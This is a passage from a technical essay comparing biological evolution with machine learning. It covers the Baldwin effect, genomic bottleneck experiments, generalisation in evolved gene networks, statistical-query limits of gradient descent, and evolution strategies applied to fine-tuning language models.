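The result depends on well-chosen numbers. A typical starting genome has ten ?s, which allow 1,024 combinations, and each organism gets 1,000 trials. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) credits an early extension of the model, Belew's (1990) *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, with pointing out this dependence. With 30 genes and still 1,000 trials, even an unlimited population would need more than 1,000 generations.

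Santos and colleagues also disputed the claim that evolution could not solve the problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up a correct genome faster than it could spread. Santos and colleagues ran the same model without learning, using only 1s and 0s in equal numbers, and the correct genome took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. In populations of 10,170 or more, it almost always took over eventually. Only about one in 19 of a correct genome's matings with random genomes produces a correct offspring, but its fitness of 20 gives it enough matings to leave about two correct offspring on average.

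That figure depends on how common the 1s are. If only a quarter of the alleles are 1s, as in Hinton and Nowlan's starting population, and a ? counts as a missing connection when there is no learning, the same calculation gives about 0.7 correct offspring. The correct genome then tends to disappear, as Hinton and Nowlan had said. Fontanari and Santos returned to the original frequencies in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) and, according to Fernando and colleagues, found that learning did make evolution significantly faster.

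Learning has this advantage only on some landscapes. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a single-peaked model in which flexible traits speed up evolution if the peak has steep sides but slow it if the peak is bell-shaped. Hinton and Nowlan had themselves written that the effect is of little interest to biologists who believe natural landscapes already have gentle slopes.

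Cooperation can also create a slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation among non-learning organisms in random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct allele. The average number of correct alleles per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16. By then, groups succeeded so often that selection for the remaining correct alleles was weak.

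Evidence from nature is much weaker than evidence from simulations. A convincing case needs a trait that organisms first acquired through learning or another flexible response and that later became genetic. Santos and colleagues discuss dark-eyed juncos that colonised coastal California, where a flexible breeding season seems to have helped them settle. Nobody had shown that the change in breeding season became genetic, so only the first half of the effect has support.

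### Encoding a parity through learning

Lifetime learning can also let organisms learn functions that selection alone cannot, such as a parity of 50 conditions. Suppose each organism finds out after every response whether it was right, and its brain can carry out Gaussian elimination. It will then identify the hidden subset after about 52 experiences. Over a life of 1,000 experiences, its performance averages about 0.95.

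A mutation that correctly fixes at birth whether one condition belongs to the subset saves the organism about one experience, which raises its performance by 0.001, while a mutation that fixes it wrongly ruins the solution. Selection can therefore build the parity into the genome one condition at a time, if it can detect such small gains. The theorem on parity covers organisms that compute a fixed function, so this does not contradict it. Here, each organism uses individual labelled examples, even though only its total performance affects the next generation. The brain in this example is artificial, and a single misleading experience could spoil its calculation.

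### Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) applied the Baldwinian scheme to small neural networks. In each generation, they fine-tuned every network on a task by gradient descent and then measured its performance. They produced the next generation by adding random noise to the weights that the three best networks had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore influenced which networks had offspring, but not the weights the offspring received.

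The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the evolved network lasted 5.3 steps before any fine-tuning, no better than the 6.9 steps of an untrained one. However, across 10,000 sampled situations, the forces it applied had nearly the same distribution as those of the ordinary genetic algorithm, so its choices were not random.

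The second task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, for instance that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, with 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning in each, the networks' error before fine-tuning stayed flat or increased. But when Midler and Vazquez trained networks from different generations to more than 99 percent accuracy, the number of epochs required fell steadily, from 1,597 with no evolution to 148 after 4,000 generations. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before birds from fish, but the evolved networks learned to separate categories at all levels at about the same time.

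The flat baseline is not very surprising, because selection never acted on performance before fine-tuning. It is less clear how much of the faster learning came from selection. Midler and Vazquez started with weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each generation. Without selection, 4,000 rounds of such noise would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly ten times their original spread. Networks with very small starting weights tend to learn slowly and in stages, so larger weights alone might explain part of both results. A lineage with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would test this. One of the two reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked for a different control, in which brief training alternates with noise, to find out how much selection contributed.

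The reported standard deviation for the 148 epochs is zero, which suggests that the repeated tests all started from the same evolved network. If so, the tests do not show how much the result would vary if the evolution were run again.

The outer loop used a lot of training compared with what it saved. If each generation contained 100 networks, as in the ordinary genetic algorithm, the experiment used 40 million epochs to save 1,449 epochs per network. About 27,600 networks would have to start from the evolved weights before the savings matched the training used. The tasks were small enough for a laptop, and the ordinary genetic algorithm solved the second one within 4,000 generations without any fine-tuning.

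*eLife* published the paper in August 2026 and assessed the investigation as "useful" and its evidence as "incomplete". The first reviewer found it implausible that a genome could carry every weight, and wanted the networks to evolve on a range of tasks. The second considered the method a rediscovery of earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues, and corrected Midler and Vazquez's claim that Hinton and Nowlan had transferred learned connections to offspring. The second reviewer also tentatively suggested that learning was faster because evolution had pushed the internal representations of all the items apart, which made the problem simpler for gradient descent.

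### The genomic bottleneck

A real genome cannot list the strength of every synapse. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at no more than two bits each, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) estimates that the brain has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. *Lost in translation* gives a far lower estimate of one bit per synapse, but even that total is about 17,000 times the capacity. Selection also adds only a limited number of bits per generation, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

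Yet many animals can do a great deal with little or no learning. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what parents can pass on through it. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size. The roundworm *C. elegans* could do without such rules, because it has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has more than enough room to list every connection.

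Zador also proposes that the bottleneck is useful, because a short description has room for general patterns but not accidental details. As support, he points out that the human genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. But even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain. The capacity argument shows that brains need wiring rules, but testing whether compression makes those rules more general requires experiments.

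Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, represented the genome as a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. The small network receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For recognising handwritten digits, a genome with 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010, or 322 times as many. Before any training of its own, the larger network classified 94 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained one. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76 percent accuracy before training, compared with 89 percent after full training.

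These networks started well but did not learn faster from there. On the photographs, their learning curves had the same shape as those of networks that started from random weights and had reached the same accuracy. Midler and Vazquez found the opposite, a poor start followed by fast learning, so a good start and fast learning are separate effects. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual. The overall sizes of starting weights can therefore speed up learning even without any useful arrangement, which may also be why Midler and Vazquez's networks learned fast.

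The evidence that compression favours general patterns is mixed. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A genome from the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights did. When only the first two layers came from the earlier task, the compressed version learned faster than the direct copy. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that compressed recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks.

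These experiments show that short descriptions of capable networks exist, at least for these tasks, but not that selection could find such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network, adjusted the genome by gradient descent until it approximately reproduced the trained weights, and repeated the cycle. They acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian evolution and biologically unrealistic. The procedure works back from a learned network to the genes that would produce it, a step that Hinton and Nowlan thought would be very hard for organisms.

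### Epigenetic inheritance and culture

Some acquired changes reach offspring without altering the DNA sequence. Epigenetic marks, such as methyl groups attached to DNA, affect how active genes are, and experience can change them. Most methylation in the human genome occurs at about 28 million sites, which could hold 3.5 megabytes at one bit each, around one two-hundredth of the capacity of the sequence. Mammals pass on much less than this, because their cells erase most of the marks soon after fertilisation and again in the cells that become eggs and sperm. Plants keep more, but in the cress *Arabidopsis* the marks change spontaneously tens of thousands of times as often as the DNA letters do, so selection has less time to act on them.

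Marks on genes are also poorly suited to recording what an animal learns, because learning changes particular synapses and an egg or sperm cell has no copy of them. The most suggestive case of inherited learning comes from *C. elegans*. Some laboratories report that worms taught to avoid a harmful bacterium passed this avoidance on for four generations through small RNA molecules, although another laboratory could not reproduce the effect beyond the first generation. Even if the effect is real, it transmits about one bit of information, namely whether to avoid that bacterium. Midler and Vazquez likewise accept that Lamarckian inheritance is possible but do not consider it a primary mechanism of evolution.

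Culture can carry far more. A book of 100,000 words is about 0.6 megabytes of plain text, so 1,250 books hold as many bytes as the human genome. Culture also avoids the restriction in Valiant's model, because a parent can describe a single experience. A parent who says that a certain berry made them ill passes on one labelled example, which can be enough to rule out a hypothesis.

Learning time limits how much culture can pass on. Speech conveys roughly 40 bits per second, so a child who listened for four hours a day would need almost 30 years to hear as many bits as the genome can hold. Teaching also doesn't copy synapses, so the child has to form its own from what it hears and sees. A computer, however, can copy a trained network's weights exactly, which matters when comparing pre-training with evolution. A skill that exists only in culture disappears if one generation fails to learn it.

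## Whether evolved solutions work in new environments

Inherited traits help offspring only if they still work in the offspring's environment. Selection favours genomes that did well in past environments, and a genome that fits those perfectly may fail in the next one. Learning theorists make the same distinction between fitting the training examples and generalising, which means giving the right answers on new inputs.

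### What the PAC guarantee covers

The PAC guarantee covers only new inputs that come from the same distribution as the examples. A distribution-independent learner can learn under any distribution, but its guarantee still covers only the one its examples came from.

Suppose a genome gives the wrong response in all dry conditions, which make up 1 percent of its lineage's experiences. Its performance is 0.98. If the climate changes and half of all experiences are dry, performance falls to 0, even though neither the genome nor the ideal function has changed. In general, if no input becomes more than c times as common, the error grows by at most a factor of c. There is no such limit for inputs that never occurred before.

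The ideal function may also change, and past experiences alone cannot determine the right responses under a new one. A guarantee would be possible again if the environments were independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each environment could then count as one example, though a lineage that had lived in three environments would have only three examples.

Valiant's definition requires that a lineage can evolve towards a new target from its present genome, and a lineage can track a target that drifts slowly enough. Neither fact implies that past evolution makes the next adaptation faster. Biologists may use "generalisation" to mean either that an organism performs well in a new environment at once, or that some of its mutants do, so the lineage adapts quickly. The main simulations test the second meaning.

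### Environments with shared parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved two kinds of simulated organism. In the first, a genome of 104 bits specified the wiring of up to 12 NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The phenotype was the function the circuit computed from four inputs, and its fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations for which its output matched a goal function. One goal was "(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)", where XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Some populations kept a single goal for 100,000 generations, while for others the goal changed every 20 generations, for example by replacing one XOR with EQ, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal.

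In the second model, the genome was a sequence of 76 RNA nucleotides, and the phenotype was the folded shape that a standard algorithm predicted for it. The goals were variants of a cloverleaf, with different hairpin loops open or closed.

A circuit that is perfect for the first goal gets only half the input combinations right after an XOR in the goal becomes an EQ, while a circuit that always answers yes would get three quarters right. The circuits themselves therefore did not generalise, but in populations that evolved under changing goals, one or two mutations were usually enough to meet an earlier goal again, often within a single generation. Populations that evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when that goal changed.

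Parter and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of population in equal numbers and set goals that neither had met. This table gives the share of contests won by populations from changing environments:

| New goal | Circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
| One unfamiliar part, same overall structure | about 70% | no significant difference in speed of adaptation |
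| Randomly chosen function | about 50% | not applicable |

The advantage thus depends on the new goal sharing the old goals' structure. The populations also lost their flexibility within a few tens of generations when the goal stopped changing and large circuits were penalized. Parter and colleagues write that even a slight pressure for small circuits is enough to cause this loss, but the penalty in this experiment was 0.2 for every gate above ten, about as much as for getting three of the 16 combinations wrong.

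### Overfitting in a gene network

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, added a process of development. Their organisms resemble insects with four parts, such as wings and antennae, each with four traits. The genome sets the starting activity of every gene and how strongly each gene activates or represses the others. The genes then act on one another repeatedly, and their final activities form the adult phenotype. Each part has two useful forms, opposite in all four traits. The environment rewards one combination of forms, and the benefit is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the adult's traits and the rewarded ones. A single genotype represents the population, and a mutant replaces it only if it is fitter.

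The full class had eight combinations, but the population evolved in environments that rewarded only three of them, with a switch every 20,000 generations. To find out what the network had learned, Kouvaris and colleagues gave it 5,000 random starting activities and recorded which adults developed. The training error compared these adults with the three rewarded combinations, and the test error compared them with all eight. The four conditions gave these results:

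| Condition | Test error |
|---|---|
| No noise and no cost | Falls, then rises while training error keeps falling |
| Random noise in the rewarded traits | Falls, then rises later |
| Cost on the squares of connection strengths | Falls, then stays low |
| Cost on the absolute connection strengths | Falls to zero, and all eight combinations develop |

The rise in the first row is overfitting, which is hard to avoid with so few environments. The parts vary independently in the full class, but across three environments the correlation between two parts must have a size of either 1/3 or 1, because three values of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. Connections that reproduce these accidental correlations raise fitness, so evolution strengthens them.

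A penalty on the absolute strengths of connections works well because weakening a connection by a given amount always reduces the penalty by the same amount, however weak the connection already is. Connections with too little benefit therefore disappear completely. With a penalty on squared strengths, this reduction shrinks as the connection weakens, so weak connections remain. Noise makes it harder to fit the exact details of past environments, but here it only delayed overfitting.

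These results depend partly on hindsight. Kouvaris and colleagues highlight the noise level and penalties that minimised the test error, but selection could not choose them that way because the test environments lie in the future. The penalty on absolute connection strengths worked over about a twofold range, but a penalty slightly above that range prevented the network from learning anything. This penalty also suits a class whose parts are independent. If useful combinations depended on weak links between parts, the penalty could do harm by removing those links.

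In the circuits of Parter and colleagues, by contrast, a penalty on size destroyed flexibility. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty removes whatever recent environments do not reward enough. When goals keep changing, that is mostly accidental connections, but when the goal is constant, it includes the parts of the circuit that would help with other goals.

### Whether evolution learns to evolve

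Selection cannot favour a gene for benefits it will bring only in the future. A mutation that strengthens the link between two genes spreads because it is useful now. But if the same link is useful in many environments, it becomes strong, and later mutations tend to change both genes' traits together. If the two traits are also useful together in future environments, the lineage will adapt faster. *The evolution of evolvability* (Kounios, 2020) reports simulations in which such links also helped later evolution avoid getting stuck at poor solutions. Past links help in this way only if the gene network can represent the regularities that past and future environments share.

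Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, propose more broadly that evolution can use past experience to direct later changes, and that this might help explain the evolution of evolvability, the organisation of ecosystems, and transitions in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one. The simulations of circuits, RNA and gene networks concern only the evolution of evolvability. For ecosystems, Watson and colleagues compare the evolution of relationships between species to unsupervised learning, in which connections come to reflect correlations without any reward for the system as a whole.

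*Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016), a popular version of the argument, suggests that when a hard problem such as evolving an eye can be solved in small steps, this may be because evolution had already found the right building blocks. To support this for a particular organ, biologists would need to show that earlier selection had made useful mutations more likely, since the problem may simply have been easier than it looked.

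Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry with the phrase "used together, fused together". In *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, Livnat (2017) explains that Watson and Szathmáry rely on accidental mutations, which selection keeps or discards, whereas he argues that the machinery of mutation does some of the learning. Genes that work together are often transcribed at the same time and in the same part of the nucleus. If this also happens in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, such genes are more likely to fuse, without any information passing from the body to the genome. Livnat also doubts that each genetic connection reduces fitness enough for selection to simplify networks, and proposes that mutational mechanisms simplify them directly.

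Livnat's main example is a fusion of two genes, TRIM5 and CypA, that protects against some viruses and arose independently in at least two lineages of monkeys. Artificial fusions of CypA with parts of other TRIM genes can protect too, which Livnat takes as a sign that the fusion with TRIM5 did not arise by chance. But two cases are few, and the TRIM5 protein already recognises the shells of incoming retroviruses, so selection may have favoured this fusion over others. A better test would be to measure how often such fusions arise in eggs and sperm, before selection acts on them.

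Valiant's model could accommodate either view, since it allows any efficient mutation procedure. But Livnat notes that learning theorists have done little with non-accidental mutation.

### Double descent and large genomes

Kouvaris and colleagues concluded that networks with more connections than necessary tend to overfit. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that a large excess of connections has the opposite effect. Frank bases this argument on double descent, a pattern seen in neural networks. As a network gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

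Linear regression on 100 noisy data points, with random independent inputs, shows what causes the peak. Noise adds about 1 times the noise variance to the expected squared error of a model with 50 parameters, about 24 times with 95 parameters, and about 25 times with 105. With 1,000 parameters it adds only 0.11 times the noise variance, though the total error may still be large for other reasons. Near the peak, matching the noise requires extreme weights. With 1,000 parameters, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the calculation assumes the learner takes the one with the smallest weights.

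In Frank's analogy, regulatory connections are the parameters, past selection is the training data, and new environments are the test data. Organisms with more complex gene regulation should therefore find more general solutions. Frank gives three reasons from machine learning: training by gradient descent favours simple solutions, spare dimensions help to separate real patterns from noise, and spare dimensions also spread errors out so that no single change in the environment exposes a large error.

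The experiments that established double descent tested networks on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, which the PAC guarantee also assumes. By analogy, they support the claim that a large genome may cope with new situations in a familiar environment, but not that it will cope with an unfamiliar environment.

The gene network of Kouvaris and colleagues also overfit, even though it had 256 possible connections and the three rewarded combinations specified only 48 trait values. A much larger network or a longer run might still have shown a second descent.

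### Whether selection favours simple solutions

Frank's argument requires selection to find general solutions among the many that fit past environments equally well. Frank leaves the question of which solutions selection finds to further work.

Suppose two signals, x1 and x4, have always been on or off together. An organism responds with ax1 + bx4, and the best response has been 1 when both are on. Any weights that add up to 1 are equally fit. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at a = b = 1/2. A lineage can also reach this solution, but neutral mutations can then carry it to a = 5 and b = −4 without loss of fitness. If x1 later turns on alone and the right response is either 0 or 1, the first solution is wrong by 1/2 and the second by at least 4.

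This drift is a reason to doubt that selection has the same bias as gradient descent. A penalty on connections would restrain it, but Frank assumes that biology penalises complexity only weakly. Another version of Frank's argument is that simple solutions occupy larger regions of parameter space. This version may apply better to selection, because a wandering lineage is more likely to find large regions. In simulations by Parter and colleagues, populations with a constant goal did move to regions where more mutations were harmless, but they were slower to adapt to related new goals.

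Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, found a different kind of bias towards simplicity. They applied the replicator equation, without mutation, to a population of functions that turn environmental cues into phenotypes. In the main version, each function was a 3 × 3 matrix, and its complexity was the number of entries that could differ from zero. Each level of complexity had 2,000 functions with random entries. Each generation had a new random cue, and a function's fitness was lower the further its response was from the ideal response plus noise.

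In each generation, the fittest member usually belonged to the most complex group, but the group that took over in the long run typically had the same complexity as the ideal function. Few complex members did well consistently, because different ones happened to fit the cue and noise of different generations. Rappeport and Nitzan express this by writing a group's growth as the fitness of its current best member multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is the best member's share of the group before selection divided by its share afterwards. For types A, B and C in the earlier example of Bayesian updating, the best type has a fitness of 4 and its share rises from 0.1 to 0.267. The Occam factor is therefore 0.375, and the group's growth is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, which equals its mean fitness.

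The Occam factor is therefore another way of describing the mean, not an additional force. The preference for matching complexity comes largely from how thinly the members are spread. To imitate a simpler ideal function, a complex member needs its extra entries to be close to zero. A random entry is within 0.1 of zero only about 8 percent of the time, so each extra entry cuts the number of good candidates to about one-twelfth. With mutation, a complex lineage could adjust its extra entries gradually, and the preference might be weaker.

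When the ideal function changed often, the winning complexity was lower than the environment's. Simple groups have higher average fitness just after a change, while complex groups need time for their best members to become common. Part of this early advantage comes from the setup, because extra random entries produce larger responses and so larger average errors.

This need not contradict Frank, because Rappeport and Nitzan replaced each ideal function with an unrelated one, leaving no shared structure for a general solution to capture. They also measured complexity by counting parameters, but in the theory behind double descent, a system with many parameters can still compute a simple function. A preference for simple behaviour therefore need not favour small genomes.

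### Bacteria, yeast and multicellular organisms

Frank predicts from theory, without new data, that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells. A comparison of the three groups would be hard to interpret, because they also differ in population size, generation time and the environments they have met. Many animals can also learn or keep their internal conditions stable, so they may cope with a new environment for reasons unrelated to the number of regulatory connections.

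Frank also predicts that older regulatory circuits generalise better than recent ones, because a large network's error can also fall, rise and fall again over training time. But circuits that fail when conditions change are less likely to become old, so old circuits would tend to be general even without this double descent.

The gene network of Kouvaris and colleagues would allow a cleaner test. One could keep the three training environments fixed and put no cost on connections, then add genes that affect development but have no direct effect on fitness, measuring the test error at each network size. If Frank is right, the error should eventually fall as the network grows, even without noise or a connection cost.

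## Gradient descent and selection compared

Frank applies results about networks trained by gradient descent to evolution. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each of a network's weights, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When it averages over enough examples, its limits are close to those of selection. But it gets far more information from each evaluation than selection does, and with small batches of examples it can sometimes exceed those limits.

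### Gradients as statistical queries

Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, y the correct label, and g_j(x) the rate at which the output changes with the weight w_j. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient for that weight is

E[(f_w(x) − y) g_j(x)] = E[f_w(x) g_j(x)] − E[y g_j(x)].

The left side is the average of a function of the input and the label, which is what a statistical query returns. A learner could therefore replace each gradient with one query per weight. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) concludes that problems that are hard to learn with statistical queries are hard for any gradient-based algorithm. The first term on the right side does not depend on the labels, and the second is a correlational statistical query (CSQ).

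Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs wx1, where x1 is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The gradient of its loss is w − E[yx1], where y is the target. If the target is x1, the gradient is w − 1 and training moves w towards 1. If the target has no correlation with x1, the gradient is w and training moves w towards 0.

With yes-or-no labels, a label-free term and a correlational one are enough to answer any statistical query, as in evolution under squared loss, but with real-number labels they are not, because a query can involve the square of the label. Suppose the label is z³ − 3z, where z is the position of the input along some hidden direction and the inputs follow independent bell curves. This label has no correlation with any linear or quadratic function of the inputs, but its square correlates with z² and so reveals the direction. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024)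 compares the number of examples needed to learn polynomials that depend on only a few directions among d inputs. CSQs need about d^(p/2) examples, where p is the lowest degree at which the label correlates with the inputs, whereas an algorithm that first transforms the labels needs about d. In the example above, p is 3, so with 10,000 inputs CSQs need roughly a million examples and the other algorithm needs roughly 10,000.

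A different loss function can remove this limitation. With absolute loss, the gradient depends on the sign of f_w(x) − y, which is not a linear function of the label. In 2024, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro proved that, for targets that depend on a few inputs, gradients of squared loss are only as powerful as correlational statistical queries, while gradients of absolute loss are as powerful as general statistical queries.

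### Small batches and high precision

In practice, stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a small batch of b examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this lets it learn more than statistical queries can. They assume that each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and is rounded to a multiple of ρ. If bρ² exceeds a certain logarithmic factor, gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries cannot. If bρ is below 1/8, some network trained by gradient descent can simulate any efficient algorithm that learns from individual examples.

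With ρ = 1/256, the second result covers batches of fewer than 32 examples, and the first covers batches larger than about 65,000 times the logarithmic factor. With ρ = 2^(−24), the second result covers batches of up to about two million examples. Neither theorem covers batch sizes between the two ranges.

High precision helps because the average of b yes-or-no values is always a multiple of 1/b. A learner given the average to within less than 1/(2b) can round it to recover the exact count. Suppose only one example in a batch of 100 begins with the bits 0110100. The share of examples that begin this way and have 1 as their eighth bit is either 0.01 or 0, which reveals that example's eighth bit. Similar queries on the same batch reveal its other bits and its label. If several examples begin this way, the procedure adds another bit to the pattern, chosen in proportion to how common each continuation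 is, and tries again with a new batch. To learn a parity of 50 conditions, a network could extract about 52 examples this way and then use Gaussian elimination.

This works only because all the entries of a gradient describe the same batch. In a population where every genome has its own experiences, selection gets only one average per batch. Abbe and colleagues cite Yang's earlier result that a learner given a single average of yes-or-no values per batch is weaker than a PAC learner, even if every average is exact. Measuring each organism's fitness perfectly would therefore not remove the limits on selection.

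The network in the proof is as artificial as Feldman's mutation procedure. Its connections and activation function are built to carry out the learning algorithm, and gradient descent only supplies the data. The theorem disproves the general claim that gradient training cannot learn more than statistical-query algorithms can, but it does not imply that ordinary networks learn more.

### One score or one number per parameter

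Testing a mutant produces one score, while backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, produces a number for every weight, or 7 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. Backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network.

An optimizer can estimate a gradient from scores alone. Changing one weight at a time takes d + 1 evaluations for d weights. Evolution strategies (ES) instead change all the weights at random, score the altered models, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored best.

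To see how many evaluations this takes, suppose that the reward is roughly linear near the current weights. Let ε be a random change whose d components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let u be its component in the direction of steepest improvement. The change in reward is proportional to u, so ES weights each ε by its u and averages over N trials. Along the steepest direction, this gives the average of u², which is about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions the expected value is 0, but chance leaves an error of about 1/√N. By Pythagoras' theorem, these errors add up to a vector of length

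√((d − 1)/N).

The error and the useful part of the estimate have the same length when N is about d, so a reasonably accurate estimate needs about as many evaluations as there are parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 7 billion parameters and 30 trials. The model then moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful direction.

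Taking many rough steps instead of a few accurate ones doesn't help if the reward curves downwards equally in all directions. Let G be the slope in the steepest direction, λ the curvature, d the number of parameters and N the number of evaluations per step. A step that moves a distance α in the steepest direction gains αG, but its sideways movement reduces the reward by about α²dλ/(2N). With the best choice of α, the net gain is NG²/(2dλ), compared with G²/(2λ) for a step along the exact gradient. Each evaluation therefore contributes 1/d of the gain from an exact gradient step, however the evaluations are divided among steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, thirty evaluations would achieve about four billionths of that gain.

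If the reward curves in only r directions, r replaces d in the calculation. When r is 1,000, thirty evaluations make 3 percent as much progress as one gradient step.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers mostly used evolution strategies (ES) on networks with at most a few million parameters, often with populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each iteration they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight, and scored each copy on the task. They subtracted the average from each score, divided by the standard deviation, and used the results to weight the 30 noise vectors in the update.

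The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two common methods of reinforcement learning, which sample many responses and make the successful ones more likely. All methods evaluated the same number of training samples. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best result from PPO or GRPO | ES |
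|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run.

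Reinforcement learning also gets only a score for each response, which makes the result less paradoxical than it sounds. Backpropagation can determine how to make a response more likely, but not how to make it more correct. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES has an advantage because it adds noise only once per model. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word, which makes it harder to tell what caused a good score. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense unless it was penalised for departing from the original model. ES did not, perhaps because it favours weights when nearby weights also score well.

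Later comparisons differ on the size of the advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used the same ES code on two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that ES scored within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, with no large lead for ES on Countdown. The table shows ES leading by more than 20 points on one of these models, Qwen, so the difference may come from how well each group ran GRPO.

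*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made large populations practical by building each perturbation from much smaller matrices. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 percent with this method and 23 percent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model with the method raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 7 to 33 percent.

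Training from scratch took far more computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model that used only integers, with populations of up to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and it did much worse with a population of two. The two models also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

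The same work proves that, if the noise is small enough, the expected ES update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. This result describes the average over infinitely many perturbations, so it does not change the number of evaluations ES needs.

### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

Pre-training seems to explain much of the difference between 30 perturbations and a million. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of perturbations that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size, though most of these perturbations helped with one task and hurt others. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, sampling thousands of perturbations at random, keeping the best 50 and combining their answers by vote did about as well as PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training compute.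 However, the final system took 50 times as much compute to run, and part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 300 perturbations per noise level. It kept the 20 that scored best and tested them on new problems. In 12 of 18 models, at least one still improved performance, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. Many apparent improvements are therefore luck, just as a mutant can seem better by chance when it has had too few experiences.

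An abundance of better models nearby cannot fully explain how ES makes progress. Dailey and colleagues tracked how many of the 30 perturbed models beat the original as ES trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Many did at first. Partway through the run none did, yet the original kept improving, whereas under Valiant's selection rule a lineage whose mutants are all harmful does not change.

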